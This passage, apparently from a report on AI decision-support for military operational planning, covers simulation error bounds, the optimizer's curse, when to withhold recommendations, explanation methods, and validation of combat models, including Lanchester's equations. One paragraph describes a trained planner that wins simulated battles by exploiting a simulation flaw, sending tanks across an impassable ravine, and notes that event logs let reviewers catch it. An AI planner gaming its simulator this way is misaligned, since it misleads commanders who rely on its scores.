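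The differences at each step can accumulate. If the starting states differ by 1 percentage point and each step adds at most 0.1 points, the gap can reach 5 points after 40 steps. A two-day operation therefore usually needs a larger allowance than a two-hour one. Developers can also allow for the gap by setting a stricter limit in the simulation. With a 5-point gap, a commander who would accept a 10% chance of failure in the world would require at most 5% in the simulation.

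A single allowance for error may also be wrong for part of an operation, because a combat simulation could be accurate for a march along a road but inaccurate for fighting in a town. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) develops error bounds that can vary with the state of the system and the control input. Each bound holds with a stated probability.

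Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive limits on a robot's failure probability from simulation runs and show how to widen them to allow for a specified difference between simulation and reality. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that such a limit is valid only if the specified difference is correct, and that a cautious estimate of that difference makes the limit less informative.

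Chen and Weng propose counting only real trials as evidence. For each possible success rate, their program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against that rate before every trial, using a set of simulators to choose the bets. If the money grows twentyfold, the program rules out that rate. Poor simulators lose bets and leave a wide range of possible rates, but they do not undermine the 95% guarantee. In the experiments, the range was about half as wide as with other methods, or about a third narrower when there were at most 30 trials.

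A brigade can't cross the same river 30 times to collect data, so it has to make a rough estimate of the discrepancy from exercises and past operations. The system should therefore report the condition with the result: about 6%, if the discrepancy adds no more than 5 points.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

The 1% limit also assumes that the staff chose the plan before seeing those 300 runs. If they tested 100 plans and picked one because it never failed, any of the 100 could have avoided failure by chance. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% risk of error by the number of plans. For 100 plans, this raises the upper limit inside the simulation from 1% to 2.5%. Vincent and colleagues used a simulated robot hand to show that such a correction is needed when choosing the best of several policies.

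Scores have the same problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average, because errors in its favour helped it to come first. For three equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30 options it is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and with 100 it is about 2.5.

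Suppose 100 plans each have a true 50% chance of success and the software runs each one 100 times. The measured success rates then have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The plan with the highest rate will appear to succeed about 62.5% of the time, which is 12.5 points too high.

The disappointment is smaller when some plans are truly better than others, because the plan with the highest estimate is then often the best one. A published correction to Smith and Winkler (2007) gives the expected disappointment for three options as 0.54 standard deviations if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. The original article gave 0.22 for the first case because of a simulation error.

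Fresh runs of the chosen plan remove the part of the excess that is due to chance, because unbiased estimates of a plan fixed in advance are correct on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2020) covers this result. But fresh runs use the same rules, so they don't correct the model's errors. Suppose the standard deviation of 5 points comes from two independent sources, with 3 points from chance and 4 from model errors that differ between plans (3² + 4² = 5²). The expected excess of 12.5 points then divides in proportion to the squares, with 4.5 points from chance and 8 from the model. Fresh runs lower the score by 4.5 points on average, which leaves it 8 points too high.

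Using more runs from the start doesn't solve this either. With unlimited runs, the error due to chance disappears, but the top plan will still look about 10 points better than it is. The part due to model error grows from 8 to 10 points because model error alone now determines which of the equally good plans ranks first.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each score with what analysts expected beforehand. Suppose analysts expect plans of this type to succeed 60% of the time on average, and both the variation between plans and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The adjustment then moves each score halfway towards 60%, so 80% becomes 70%. If the scoring errors were larger, it would move each score further towards 60%. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes an overlapping article,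 published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

If every score is equally uncertain, the adjustment lowers expectations without changing the ranking of the plans, but it can change the ranking when some plans depend on less reliable parts of the model. For example, if the standard deviation of the scoring error for an urban attack is 10 points, its score moves four fifths of the way towards 60%. A score of 80% then falls to 64%, below that of a road march whose score falls from 75% to 67.5%. To make this adjustment, analysts have to estimate how large the model's errors are.

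### When to withhold a recommendation

Software can always rank one plan first, even when the scores give no good reason to prefer it. Developers therefore need rules for when the software should leave the choice open.

Let *C* be the loss from acting on an unsound plan divided by the gain from acting on a sound one, both measured against what the staff would have done without the system. A recommendation is worth following only if the chance that the plan is unsound is below 1/(1 + *C*). If *C* is 20, a value invented for illustration, the threshold is 4.8%. Plans that pass the simulation meet this standard if 2.7% of them are unsound, but not if a shared map error raises the share to 8.3%. The staff can't tell from the simulation runs which case applies, so they have to check the map.

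The system should also withhold a ranking when plausible versions of the model reverse it by a large margin. Suppose the brigade is choosing between a night crossing by boat and a plan that combines a feint at the bridge with a crossing upstream. Analysts test both plans with different values for the chance per minute that Red detects a boat, and obtain the following chances of success, which are invented for illustration.

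| | Detection 0.2 | Detection 0.3 | Detection 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats by night | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Feint at the bridge, cross upstream | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

At the standard detection rate of 0.3, the boats lead by 3 percentage points. Several thousand runs would show that this lead isn't due to chance. At 0.4, the boats are 7 points behind. If intelligence officers can't rule out 0.4, the system shouldn't present the boats as the better plan. It should show both plans and the detection rate at which their order changes, about 0.33. The staff can then send a patrol to find out how closely Red watches the river. If there is no time for that, the commander may prefer the feint because its chance of success hardly changes with the detection rate.

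If one version of the model gives two plans 0.80 and 0.79 and another gives them 0.79 and 0.80, either plan will do, so the reversal isn't a reason to withhold a recommendation. Analysts could reverse almost any ranking by trying enough versions of the model, and an officer who dislikes the leading plan could keep looking for one in which it loses. To prevent this, the staff should agree on which versions are plausible, and on how large a loss would matter, before they see the scores.

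Analysts can sometimes compare two plans even when the discrepancy is large. If both plans use the same bridge at the same hour, a mistake about the bridge may shift both success rates equally, leaving the difference unchanged. Analysts could then rank the plans even if each rate might be wrong by 5 points. An air assault and a river crossing depend on different parts of the model, so their errors may differ, and a 3-point difference between their success rates would mean very little.

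The system should also withhold its recommendation if the plan depends on conditions outside the range analysts have tested, or if the plan failed a rule and the software could not repair it. A staff in a hurry will soon stop using a system that withholds too often, just as pilots would have switched off a collision-avoidance system that pulled up unnecessarily. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, and a headquarters could similarly set the threshold for withholding in each operation. A commander whose position is about to fall may reasonably accept a 10% chance that a plan is unsound, while one with two days to prepare would probably ask for more checks.

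## Explaining a recommendation from simulation runs

When software recommends route B over route A for a relief convoy, the simulation runs can explain why B scored higher, but not why a neural network proposed B, because that depends on the network's parameters, which the simulation doesn't use. A vendor who advertises an "explainable" planner may mean that it explains the score or that it explains the proposal.

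### When the score is enough

A commander choosing between routes mostly needs to know what is likely to happen on each one and what those outcomes depend on. The simulation runs contain this information, to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

The people who maintain the planner need more than an explanation of each plan's score. A planner might never propose a night crossing because every order in its training data described a daytime attack. Each plan on its shortlist could have a sound explanation of its score, but the maintainers couldn't tell from those explanations that a better kind of plan was missing. Similarly, an investigator who wants to prevent a repeat of a failed operation has to find out what in the order or the training data led to the bad proposal.

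Developers can look for such a bias without reading the planner's parameters. They give the planner the same order many times, change one detail, such as the phase of the moon or the name of the enemy, and measure how the proposals change. This test shows which details influence the planner's proposals, but not how they do so.

Another approach is to build a simpler model of the learned policy. Madumal, Miller and colleagues did this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) for programs that had learned to play games and control simple machines. A person first draws a graph of what affects what. In a simplified version of StarCraft II, for example, supply depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers, which affects how many enemy units the player destroys. Regression on recorded play then estimates the strength of each link. TNO's concept network also takes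 its relations from an expert and their strengths from data.

To check the model, the researchers used it to predict what the learned policy would do next. It was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, where the policy had only four actions, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method couldn't handle well. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added a decision tree that imitates the policy and reached 68% for the robot. When such a model predicts the wrong action, it explains a decision the policy did not make. A planner that writes whole courses of action has far more than four options, so the model's predictions would probably be less accurate than in StarCraft. Research on using causal graphs for explanation continues, for example in *CausalXRL* (2026).

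### From a log of events to a cause

The simplest way to explain a simulation run is to recount what happened in it. The simulation must log every event with its time, the units involved, the rule that applied, any random draw and the earlier events that made it possible. Software can then trace the outcome back to its causes. For example, in a failed run on route A, the convoy missed its deadline because it turned back at the river, and it turned back because the bridge was unusable in that run's starting situation.

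A single run can't show which failures are common, so analysts need to count failures across many runs. With the invented chances of success used earlier for the convoy, 1,000 runs on route A would include about 800 with a passable bridge, of which 40 fail, and 200 with an unusable one, of which 180 fail. The bridge was therefore unusable in 180 of the 220 failures, or 82%. If the software replays only the most dramatic failure, perhaps one with lorries burning on an intact bridge, the commander will get the wrong idea of what usually goes wrong. It would be better to show a typical run for each kind of failure and the percentage of failures that are of that kind.

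An event that precedes a failure may not have caused it. If a lorry broke down an hour before the convoy turned back, the log will show both events. Analysts can rerun the simulation with the same random numbers but without the breakdown, and if the convoy still turns back, the breakdown did not change the outcome. The program must assign each event its own random numbers. Otherwise, removing the breakdown shifts all the later draws, and the analysts are comparing runs that differ in more than the breakdown.

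Reviewers can also use event logs to find cases where a planner scores well by exploiting a flaw in the simulation. For example, a trained planner may win 95% of its simulated battles by sending tanks across a ravine that is impassable in reality. An officer who knows the ground will object when she reads in the log that the tanks crossed there.

People also explain actions by what those actions make possible. Before designing its method, the follow-up study had 30 people watch a StarCraft program and explain its behaviour in their own words. Most of the 240 explanations mentioned a future action that depended on the current one. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For instance, clearing a track to the riverbank lets engineers bring up the floating bridge that gets the second battalion across, though the clearing itself does no harm to the enemy.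 The researchers had no written rules, so they trained a network to predict which action each step was preparing for. A combat simulation already has such preconditions in its rules and can record them directly in its log, which is an advantage of an explicit simulation over a learned policy alone.

### Which factors change the outcome most

In data farming, analysts run a simulation many times with different inputs to find out which inputs matter. *Operational Planning Decision Support using Multi Dimensional Data Farming* divides the process into four steps. Analysts create the scenario, set values and ranges for its parameters, run it, and analyse and visualise the results. For the convoy, they might vary the state of the bridge, the weather, the departure time and the number of lorries. Five values for each of these four factors give 625 combinations, which is manageable. Ten factors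 would give almost ten million, so analysts would have to choose a sample that covers the possibilities reasonably evenly.

Three NATO research groups developed data farming for military use. MSG-088 set out the concept, MSG-124 turned it into decision support, and MSG-155 built web-based services that let analysts run their own experiments. MSG-124's final report is *Developing Actionable Data Farming Decision Support for NATO* (NATO STO, 2018). According to Halldale's *NATO Collaboration Support Office Stresses Importance of Data Farming*, MSG-124 worked on operation planning and cyber defence, and one subgroup built DFTOP, a planning tool that supplies raw data to operational analysts. More recent work adds a machine-learning assistant that runs the experiments and searches for good settings automatically. Its developers examined it in 2024 at CWIX, a NATO interoperability exercise.

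A ranking of factors is easy to misread because it depends on the ranges the analysts chose. When the bridge can be open or closed, its state changes route A's chance of success by 85 percentage points, probably far more than any other factor. If the software has accepted the classifier's label and left the bridge open in every run, the bridge won't appear in the ranking.

Davis and Bigelow (2003), in *Motivated Metamodels*, studied a simulation in which Blue uses aircraft and other long-range weapons, which they call shooters, to halt an invading army. Losing one shooter to air defences had exactly the same effect as starting with one fewer. Yet a standard statistical procedure kept the initial number of shooters as an important factor and dropped the losses, because the initial number varied much more in the sample. A general who used that ranking to set priorities would see no reason to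 protect the aircraft. Software should therefore show the range over which each factor was varied, and intelligence officers should set those ranges by what they consider plausible.

### Why B and not A, and what would change the answer

Madumal and colleagues cite research which found that people most often want explanations for "why" and "why not" questions. A contrastive explanation answers both by comparing the recommended plan with a named alternative and leaving out whatever they have in common. Analysts can produce one by running both plans from the same starting situations, with the same random events, and looking for what makes the results differ. The convoy takes the same lorries and drivers on either route, so the explanation is just that A needs the bridge and there is a one-in-five chance that lorries can't cross it.

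In the StarCraft experiment, a viewer could ask why the program had built a supply depot instead of barracks. The method compared the current state, which had one supply depot, with the three-depot state in which barracks would have been the better choice. It then reported that the program had built the depot to increase the number of depots. Software that always compares its recommendation with the weakest alternative will make the recommendation look better than it is, so the staff should be able to name the alternative, including a plan of their own.

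For a staff that still has time, the most useful explanation may be the smallest change that would reverse the advice. The software recommends route B because the probability that the bridge is passable, 0.80, is below the threshold of about 0.88. The odds that the bridge is passable are 4 to 1 and would have to reach 7.5 to 1, so a reconnaissance report would reverse the advice if it was at least 1.9 times as likely with a passable bridge as with an unusable one. The patrol's report, which is three times as likely, is strong enough to do this, but a villager's rumour that is only 1.5 times as likely is not.

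Besides the bridge, the risk of an ambush could reverse the advice. B's 0.85 chance of success assumes that there is no ambush. With the earlier figures, a 16% probability of an ambush would make the two routes equal, and the staff's estimate after the drone flight was about 15%. An explanation that mentioned only the bridge would be accurate but omit the assumption closest to changing the decision.

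Software can find these thresholds by varying one input until the ranking changes, but it should also vary inputs in pairs. With a 10% chance of an ambush on route B, the bridge threshold drops from 0.88 to 0.83, so weaker evidence about the bridge would justify route A.

The reported change must also be something a person could observe or bring about. In one example from the follow-up study, the software reached its answer by reducing the number of barracks from 3 to 1.99. That is harmless in a game, but a planning display should show the change as something a patrol can look for.

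A list of assumptions completes the explanation. Software can compile it by picking out every value in the starting situation and rule tables that is a default, an estimate or an old report, along with the person or sensor that supplied it. A large simulation may have thousands of these assumptions, too many to read. Sorting them by how small a change would reverse the advice puts those about the bridge and the ambush at the top. But the list contains only what was recorded. If the simulation treats unseen ground as empty by default, the assumption that there is no ambush will appear only if the software notes which areas it treated as empty.

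### Simple causal models of a large simulation

Even a good list of factors doesn't show a commander how they fit together. In *Meta Models to Aid Planning of Intelligent Machines*, Davis and Bigelow argue that people choosing between plans need to understand why one is better and be able to explain it to others. They believe faster computers will not remove this need.

Their answer is the motivated metamodel. A metamodel is a small model that approximates a large one, such as the surrogate networks described earlier, which are built for speed. A motivated metamodel is meant to aid understanding, so analysts first work out roughly how causes produce effects in the simulation, write that as a formula, and then use statistics to fit the formula to the runs.

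To test the idea, Davis and Bigelow ran their simulation of the invasion 1,000 times, varying 25 inputs. The outcome was how far Red advanced before it stopped, from 0 to 600 kilometres. They then fitted four metamodels, each using more knowledge of the problem than the last.

| Metamodel | Inputs kept | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the original inputs | 14 | 140 km |
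| Regression that also uses combined inputs | 10 | 84 km |
| Causal formula with a rough average for Blue's strength | 5 | 30 km |
| Causal formula with an exact calculation | 5 | 8 km |

The linear regression was least accurate in the runs that mattered most, those in which Red reached its objective. It predicted that Red would stop short in 92% of these 421 runs. It also implied that Blue could guarantee a short Red advance just by improving its munitions enough, whatever else went wrong.

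The rough causal formula corrects this. Without its fitted corrections, and for the strategy in which Blue attacks the whole enemy column, it amounts to

*D* = *V* × (*T* + *S*/*N* − *d*)

Here *D* is the distance Red advances and *V* is its speed per day. *T* is the number of days before Blue can attack effectively, and *d* is the number of days before Red starts to move. *S* is the number of shooter-days needed to destroy enough vehicles, where one shooter-day is one aircraft or launcher operating for one day, and *N* is the average number of shooters.

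Suppose, using invented figures, that Red starts at once and moves 50 kilometres a day. Blue needs two days before it can attack, and its 250 shooters then need four days to supply the 1,000 shooter-days required to stop Red. Red advances 50 × (2 + 4), or 300 kilometres. Weapons twice as effective would halve the shooter-days and reduce the advance to 200 kilometres. But even perfect weapons could not reduce it below 100 kilometres, because Red covers that distance before Blue attacks. Davis and Bigelow call a requirement such as attacking soon enough a critical component, meaning that strength elsewhere can't make up for failing it. A commander can understand this from the formula and argue about each figure.

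In this experiment, the metamodels became both simpler and more accurate until the last step, when simplicity and accuracy conflicted. The final metamodel reduced the error from 30 to 8 kilometres by replacing the simple ratio *S*/*N* with the solution of an integral equation. Davis and Bigelow doubted that many analysts would show an integral to a client, much less try to explain it. A staff could reasonably use the rough formula for discussion and the full simulation for the figures. But if the two rank a pair of plans differently, the formula isn't a valid explanation of that recommendation.

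The experiment was a favourable case because Davis and Bigelow already knew the simulation well, it had no random events, and they measured the errors on the same runs they had used for fitting. The five inputs of the causal formulas also combined many original ones. For example, *S* depends on the number of enemy vehicles, the effectiveness of the weapons and the stock of the best munitions. Davis and Bigelow did not test whether decision-makers understood or used the formulas, and said this needed empirical work.

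They also warn that a metamodel can be accurate on average but badly wrong under a small set of conditions, for example when two of Blue's capabilities are weak at the same time. An enemy has good reason to look for such conditions, so analysts should ask what a clever opponent would try and sample those cases heavily before they trust the formula. The method has since gained official support in a related field. According to IDA, a research institute that works for the US government, the Pentagon's test office recommended in 2017 that evaluators use metamodels to understand simulations of conditions they can't test.

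### When a language model describes the runs

Nobody can read the log of a thousand runs, so developers may well ask a language model to summarise it, but the summary can be fluent and wrong. In the invented example, 180 of the 220 failures on route A began with an unusable bridge. The model might instead write that most convoys failed in ambushes at the bridge, because such ambushes are common in military writing. It might also swap the figures for the two routes or present one memorable run as typical. Running the simulation again won't reveal these errors, because they were introduced in the summary.

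Developers can tie each statement to logged events by requiring the language model to attach a database query to every sentence. For example, a query might calculate the share of failed runs on route A in which the bridge was unusable. An ordinary program runs the query and inserts the answer, 82%, so the language model never writes a figure itself. If a sentence has no query, or its query finds no matching events, the program deletes the sentence. An officer who doubts a sentence can open the runs used in its query.

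The model could still write "ambush" and attach a query that counts convoys turning back, so that the program inserts a correct figure into a false sentence. Fixed templates prevent this because the same code sets both the wording and the query. Both StarCraft studies generated their explanations from simple templates, which produce clumsy sentences but can't introduce an event that didn't happen.

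Causal claims need a stricter check. Analysts can confirm from a log that the bridge was unusable and that the convoy failed, but saying that the convoy failed because of the bridge also implies that it would have got through if the bridge had been usable. Software should make that claim only after analysts have compared the outcomes with and without a usable bridge. A summary can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence is true. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring every summary to include the success rate, the most common failure and the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation.

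### Whether explanations improve decisions

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched short clips of a program playing StarCraft II. The first group received no explanations, and the second was told only which variable an action was likely to increase. The third received short causal explanations, and the fourth received detailed ones. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the program would do next. They scored two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

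The group with short causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16 points, compared with 8.97 for the group that learned about single variables and 8.53 for the group without explanations. Both differences were statistically significant. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, people predicted about 68% of actions correctly with short causal explanations and 53% without any. The group with detailed causal explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than no explanation, so the extra detail didn't help.

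Trust did not rise significantly in any group. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the program, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". Participants given causal explanations made better predictions but did not report significantly better understanding, so self-reports are evidently a poor measure of whether an explanation helped.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tested 90 people in three StarCraft scenarios. Each person received a different type of explanation in each scenario. The new "distal" explanations also included the future action that the current action would make possible. The table gives the share of correct answers.

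| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the program | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives both figures for causal explanations in the first scenario. Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task. Causal explanations were not clearly better than no explanation in the rescue and building tasks, so these results only partly support the earlier one.

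The building task is the closest of the three to decision support, because participants chose their own next action to best support the program instead of predicting what the program would do. A distal explanation names what the program is preparing for, which is what a partner most needs to know. This probably accounts for much of the rise from 50% to 81%, though the researchers say the reason needs further study.

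These results are encouraging for explanations that name causes and later steps, but the participants were not soldiers, and the clips lasted seconds. More importantly, neither study tested whether an explanation helps people reject bad advice. In research that Probasco and colleagues cite, made-up justifications led people to accept wrong recommendations more often. Studies that measure only trust can't answer that question either. The distal study makes this criticism of an experiment on human-robot teams, in which participants reported more trust but may not have understood the robot any better.

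A test for military use should therefore include unsound recommendations and report separately how often people accept those and the sound ones. In an invented example, 80 of 100 recommended plans are sound. Without explanations, officers accept 70% of the sound plans and 40% of the unsound ones, so they make 68 correct decisions by accepting 56 sound plans and rejecting 12 unsound ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of both and make 72 + 2 = 74 correct decisions. They make more correct decisions overall, but they accept 10 more unsound plans as well as 16 more sound ones. If acting on an unsound plan loses more than 1.6 times what acting on a sound one gains, the officers would have done better without the explanations.

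## Validating the parts and the combination before use

A clear explanation of why route B scored higher is of little use if the simulation models bridges and lorries incorrectly. Before a staff relies on a decision-support system, somebody has to check that the software does what its designers specified (verification) and that it represents the real world well enough for a stated use (validation). Accreditation is the official decision to accept the software for that use. A simulation can pass verification and still fail validation, for example if it calculates correctly from the wrong fuel table.

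### The rules in force

The main US policy on simulations is Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, which applies to any model that supports the department's decisions. It took effect on 17 September 2024 and replaced a 2009 edition. The Pentagon's operational testers issued two manuals on 9 December 2024. Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation*, covers simulations, and Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, covers AI-enabled systems. Both implement a testing instruction dated the same day, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* (entries up to April 2026).

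Neither manual fits planning software well. The simulation manual applies to simulations that supply results in place of live tests, whereas the simulation in a planning tool is part of the product. The AI manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the classifier that examines the bridge, but not a language model that drafts plans or a policy trained by repeated play. Another Pentagon test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that methods for assessing such systems are still emerging. Testers can still take most of what they need from the two manuals.

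NATO countries can also use the Generic Methodology for Verification and Validation (GM-VV), which a NATO research group helped to develop and SISO published in three volumes in 2012 and 2013. Users start with the model's intended purpose and derive from it the acceptance criteria and the evidence that each criterion needs. They then argue from the evidence they obtained to an acceptance recommendation, so missing evidence leaves a visible gap in the argument.

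### Stating the intended use

Under the US instruction, a statement of intended use describes the class of problems, how people will apply the simulation and what kind of output they will use. "Supports operational planning" is too vague to test. A usable statement for the river crossing might be "to compare plans for a brigade crossing that lasts up to 48 hours, against a mechanised enemy in open farmland, by running each plan 1,000 times and reporting the difference in success rates". This use excludes street fighting, casualty forecasts and deciding whether to cross at all.

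Decision-makers have to help write the statement. The National Research Council's *Defense Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (2006) describes a study of how to produce tritium for nuclear weapons, in which analysts set out to score five technologies and six sites on 23 criteria. Partway through, they learned from a senior official's briefing that the choice of site was a minor issue. The decision depended on uncertainty about costs and about whether production would be timely and sufficient, so the analysts switched to a different kind of model.

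Testers also need pass marks before they see any results. For the river crossing, these might require simulated march times to be within 15% of measured ones in nine cases out of ten, and allow at most 5% of recommended plans to be unsound (these figures are invented).

### Verifying the code

Programmers can verify much of a simulation by giving it problems with known answers. A tank with fuel for 80 kilometres must stop at 80 kilometres. Vehicles destroyed plus vehicles surviving must equal the number at the start. If Blue and Red have identical forces on symmetrical ground, swapping them should produce mirrored results.

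Rules that involve chance need many test runs. The observation post in the earlier example should detect 83% of passing columns, so 10,000 runs should give a figure between about 82.5% and 84%. If a programmer shortens the time step from a minute to 30 seconds but forgets to lower the 0.3 chance of detection per step, the program draws ten random numbers instead of five. The detection rate then rises to 97%, which nobody would notice by watching the map.

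The software that translates plans into orders needs the same validation, and so does the event log, because explanations depend on it. If the log records a different rule from the one the program applied, the staff will get a false explanation even if the result is correct.

### Comparing the simulation with data and expert judgement

The simulation's smallest parts are the easiest to validate, because analysts can compare simulated march speeds, fuel consumption and detection ranges with measurements from exercises. The Department of Defense's simulation manual requires the live and simulated tests to have matching conditions. It also forbids validating a model with data used to create, fit or train it. If analysts took the fuel rate for mud from last year's exercise, they need data from a different exercise to check it.

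When there are no measurements to compare a simulation with, experts can still judge some of its behaviour. Officers can read the log of a simulated battle and object that no battalion could have turned round that quickly. In a stricter test, analysts mix these logs with logs from real exercises, remove the labels and ask the officers to tell them apart. If the officers do no better than chance, the simulation at least looks realistic to them. But the officers and the simulation's programmers may have learned from the same doctrine, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about an enemy who fights differently.

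### Lanchester's equations and two real battles

Comparing a whole simulated battle with a real one is much harder. The attempts that analysts have studied most concern a pair of equations that Frederick Lanchester proposed in Britain during the First World War, and that M. Osipov developed independently in Russia. According to Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, models of warfare widely use these equations and their extensions to calculate losses. In their basic form they are

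d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of soldiers on the two sides. Each soldier on the first side puts *a* opponents out of action per unit of time, and each soldier on the second puts *b*. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the fight, which analysts call the square law. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones to the end, the larger side has √(1,000² − 800²), or 600, left.

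The equations above describe aimed fire. For unaimed fire into an area, losses also depend on the number of targets in the area, which gives d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*. Under this linear law, equally effective sides lose equal numbers, and the larger side has only 200 left. In a third version, the log law, each side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

The choice of law can change which plan looks best. Suppose the larger side, with 1,000 soldiers, could fight the enemy's 800 in two groups of 400, one after the other. Under the square law, it would finish with √(1,000² − 400² − 400²), or about 825 soldiers, instead of the 600 it would have left after fighting all 800 at once. Under the linear law, it would have 200 left either way. Dividing the enemy will therefore improve a plan's results in a simulation that uses the square law, but not in one that uses the linear law.

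Testing the laws requires daily records of strengths and losses, which historians have assembled for very few battles. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, dates the database for the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 to 1989 and the one for Kursk, fought in 1943, to 1996. Jerome Bracken combined the three laws in one formula in 1995. Leaving out a factor for which side was attacking, it is

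d*A*/d*t* = −*bBᵖA^q*

with a matching equation for *B*. The square law has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, the linear law has both equal to 1, and the log law has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, review what followed. Bracken fitted the formula to ten days of the Ardennes campaign and concluded in favour of the linear law. Hartley used all 32 days, dropped the factor for attack and defence, and found a mixture of the log and linear laws. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, also used the whole campaign, added air sorties and found that neither the linear law nor the square law fitted.

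Lucas and Turkes explain that analysts could draw such different conclusions from one campaign because many combinations of parameters fit the data about equally well, and none of the three laws fits either battle particularly well or consistently beats the others. Pincombe and colleagues report that the laws in that study accounted for about 30% of the variation in losses for the Ardennes, with tanks, carriers, artillery and soldiers combined into a single measure of strength, and about 10% for Kursk.

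Lucas and Dinges got a better fit to the Kursk data by counting only the troops who were fighting each day. The linear law then accounted for 0.62 of the variation, the log law for 0.54 and the square law for 0.29. When they split the battle into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, all three laws reached about 0.8. A model that used only the average losses in each phase did equally well, so the equations added almost nothing once an analyst knew what kind of fighting was going on.

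Pincombe and colleagues found that, in the Kursk data, the Soviet side suffered relatively heavier losses when it had relatively more troops, which is the opposite of what the square law predicts. One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect a hard fight, so troop numbers partly reflect expected losses. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it explains the whole pattern. They also found that German ammunition use, multiplied by the number of Soviet troops, had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. From the fourth day on, however, ammunition use was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, so headcount was evidently a poor measure of how much shooting there was.

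With the right coefficients, all three laws give about the same losses for a battle that has already happened, so Lucas and Turkes conclude that it doesn't matter which one an analyst uses. The choice can matter when comparing plans, though, because the laws can give different answers on something as basic as whether dividing the enemy helps, and these data don't show which law is right.

These studies also estimated their coefficients from the battles they were trying to explain, so under the Pentagon's current rule the fits would not count as validation. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) aimed to improve the fit by adding variables. Extra adjustable variables improve almost any fit, so a better match is weak evidence unless it also holds for another battle.

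Comparisons of complete simulations with history are rarer still. The US Army tested one of its campaign models against the Ardennes data. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) calls this test "one of the few actual validations ever done" outside the institute's own work. The Army's analysis centre no longer uses that model, and according to the institute nobody has validated a simulation against the Kursk data. The institute developed the Kursk database, so it has an interest in its use.

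### The "base of sand" and what has changed since

In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) criticised the Pentagon's whole approach to combat models as "fatally flawed", drawing on a workshop of scientists and analysts who had built and used such models. The department was working hard to connect its models and run war games over networks, but took far too little interest in whether the models' content was right. Developers seldom tested the models well, users were unsure what the models assumed, and no national office was responsible for improving matters. Above all, the field lacked an active military science to supply theories and test them.

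Others had made similar complaints. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had described the scientific understanding of war as "relatively primitive". In 1975, John Stockfisch of RAND had called for moving talent from model building to empirical work, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017).

Davis and Blumenthal wanted a new office to sponsor historical research and comparisons between models. They did not want it to accredit models centrally, because they thought that would lead to "bureaucratic mischief". They also disliked the word "validation" because it suggests too much certainty. They thought combat models should be used much less as "answer machines" and more to set out what people know and explore what they don't.

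The Pentagon has since answered the procedural part of this criticism. Under the 2024 instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether models represent foreign forces accurately, and each service has the final say for its own forces. Accreditation applies to a specific use, as Davis and Blumenthal would have wanted. The simulation manual requires estimates of uncertainty, including constant errors that more runs can't reduce. In *Modeling for Campaign Analysis*, Hillestad, Bennett and Moore (1996) also recommended critical peer review and a set of models with different capabilities instead of one "supermodel".

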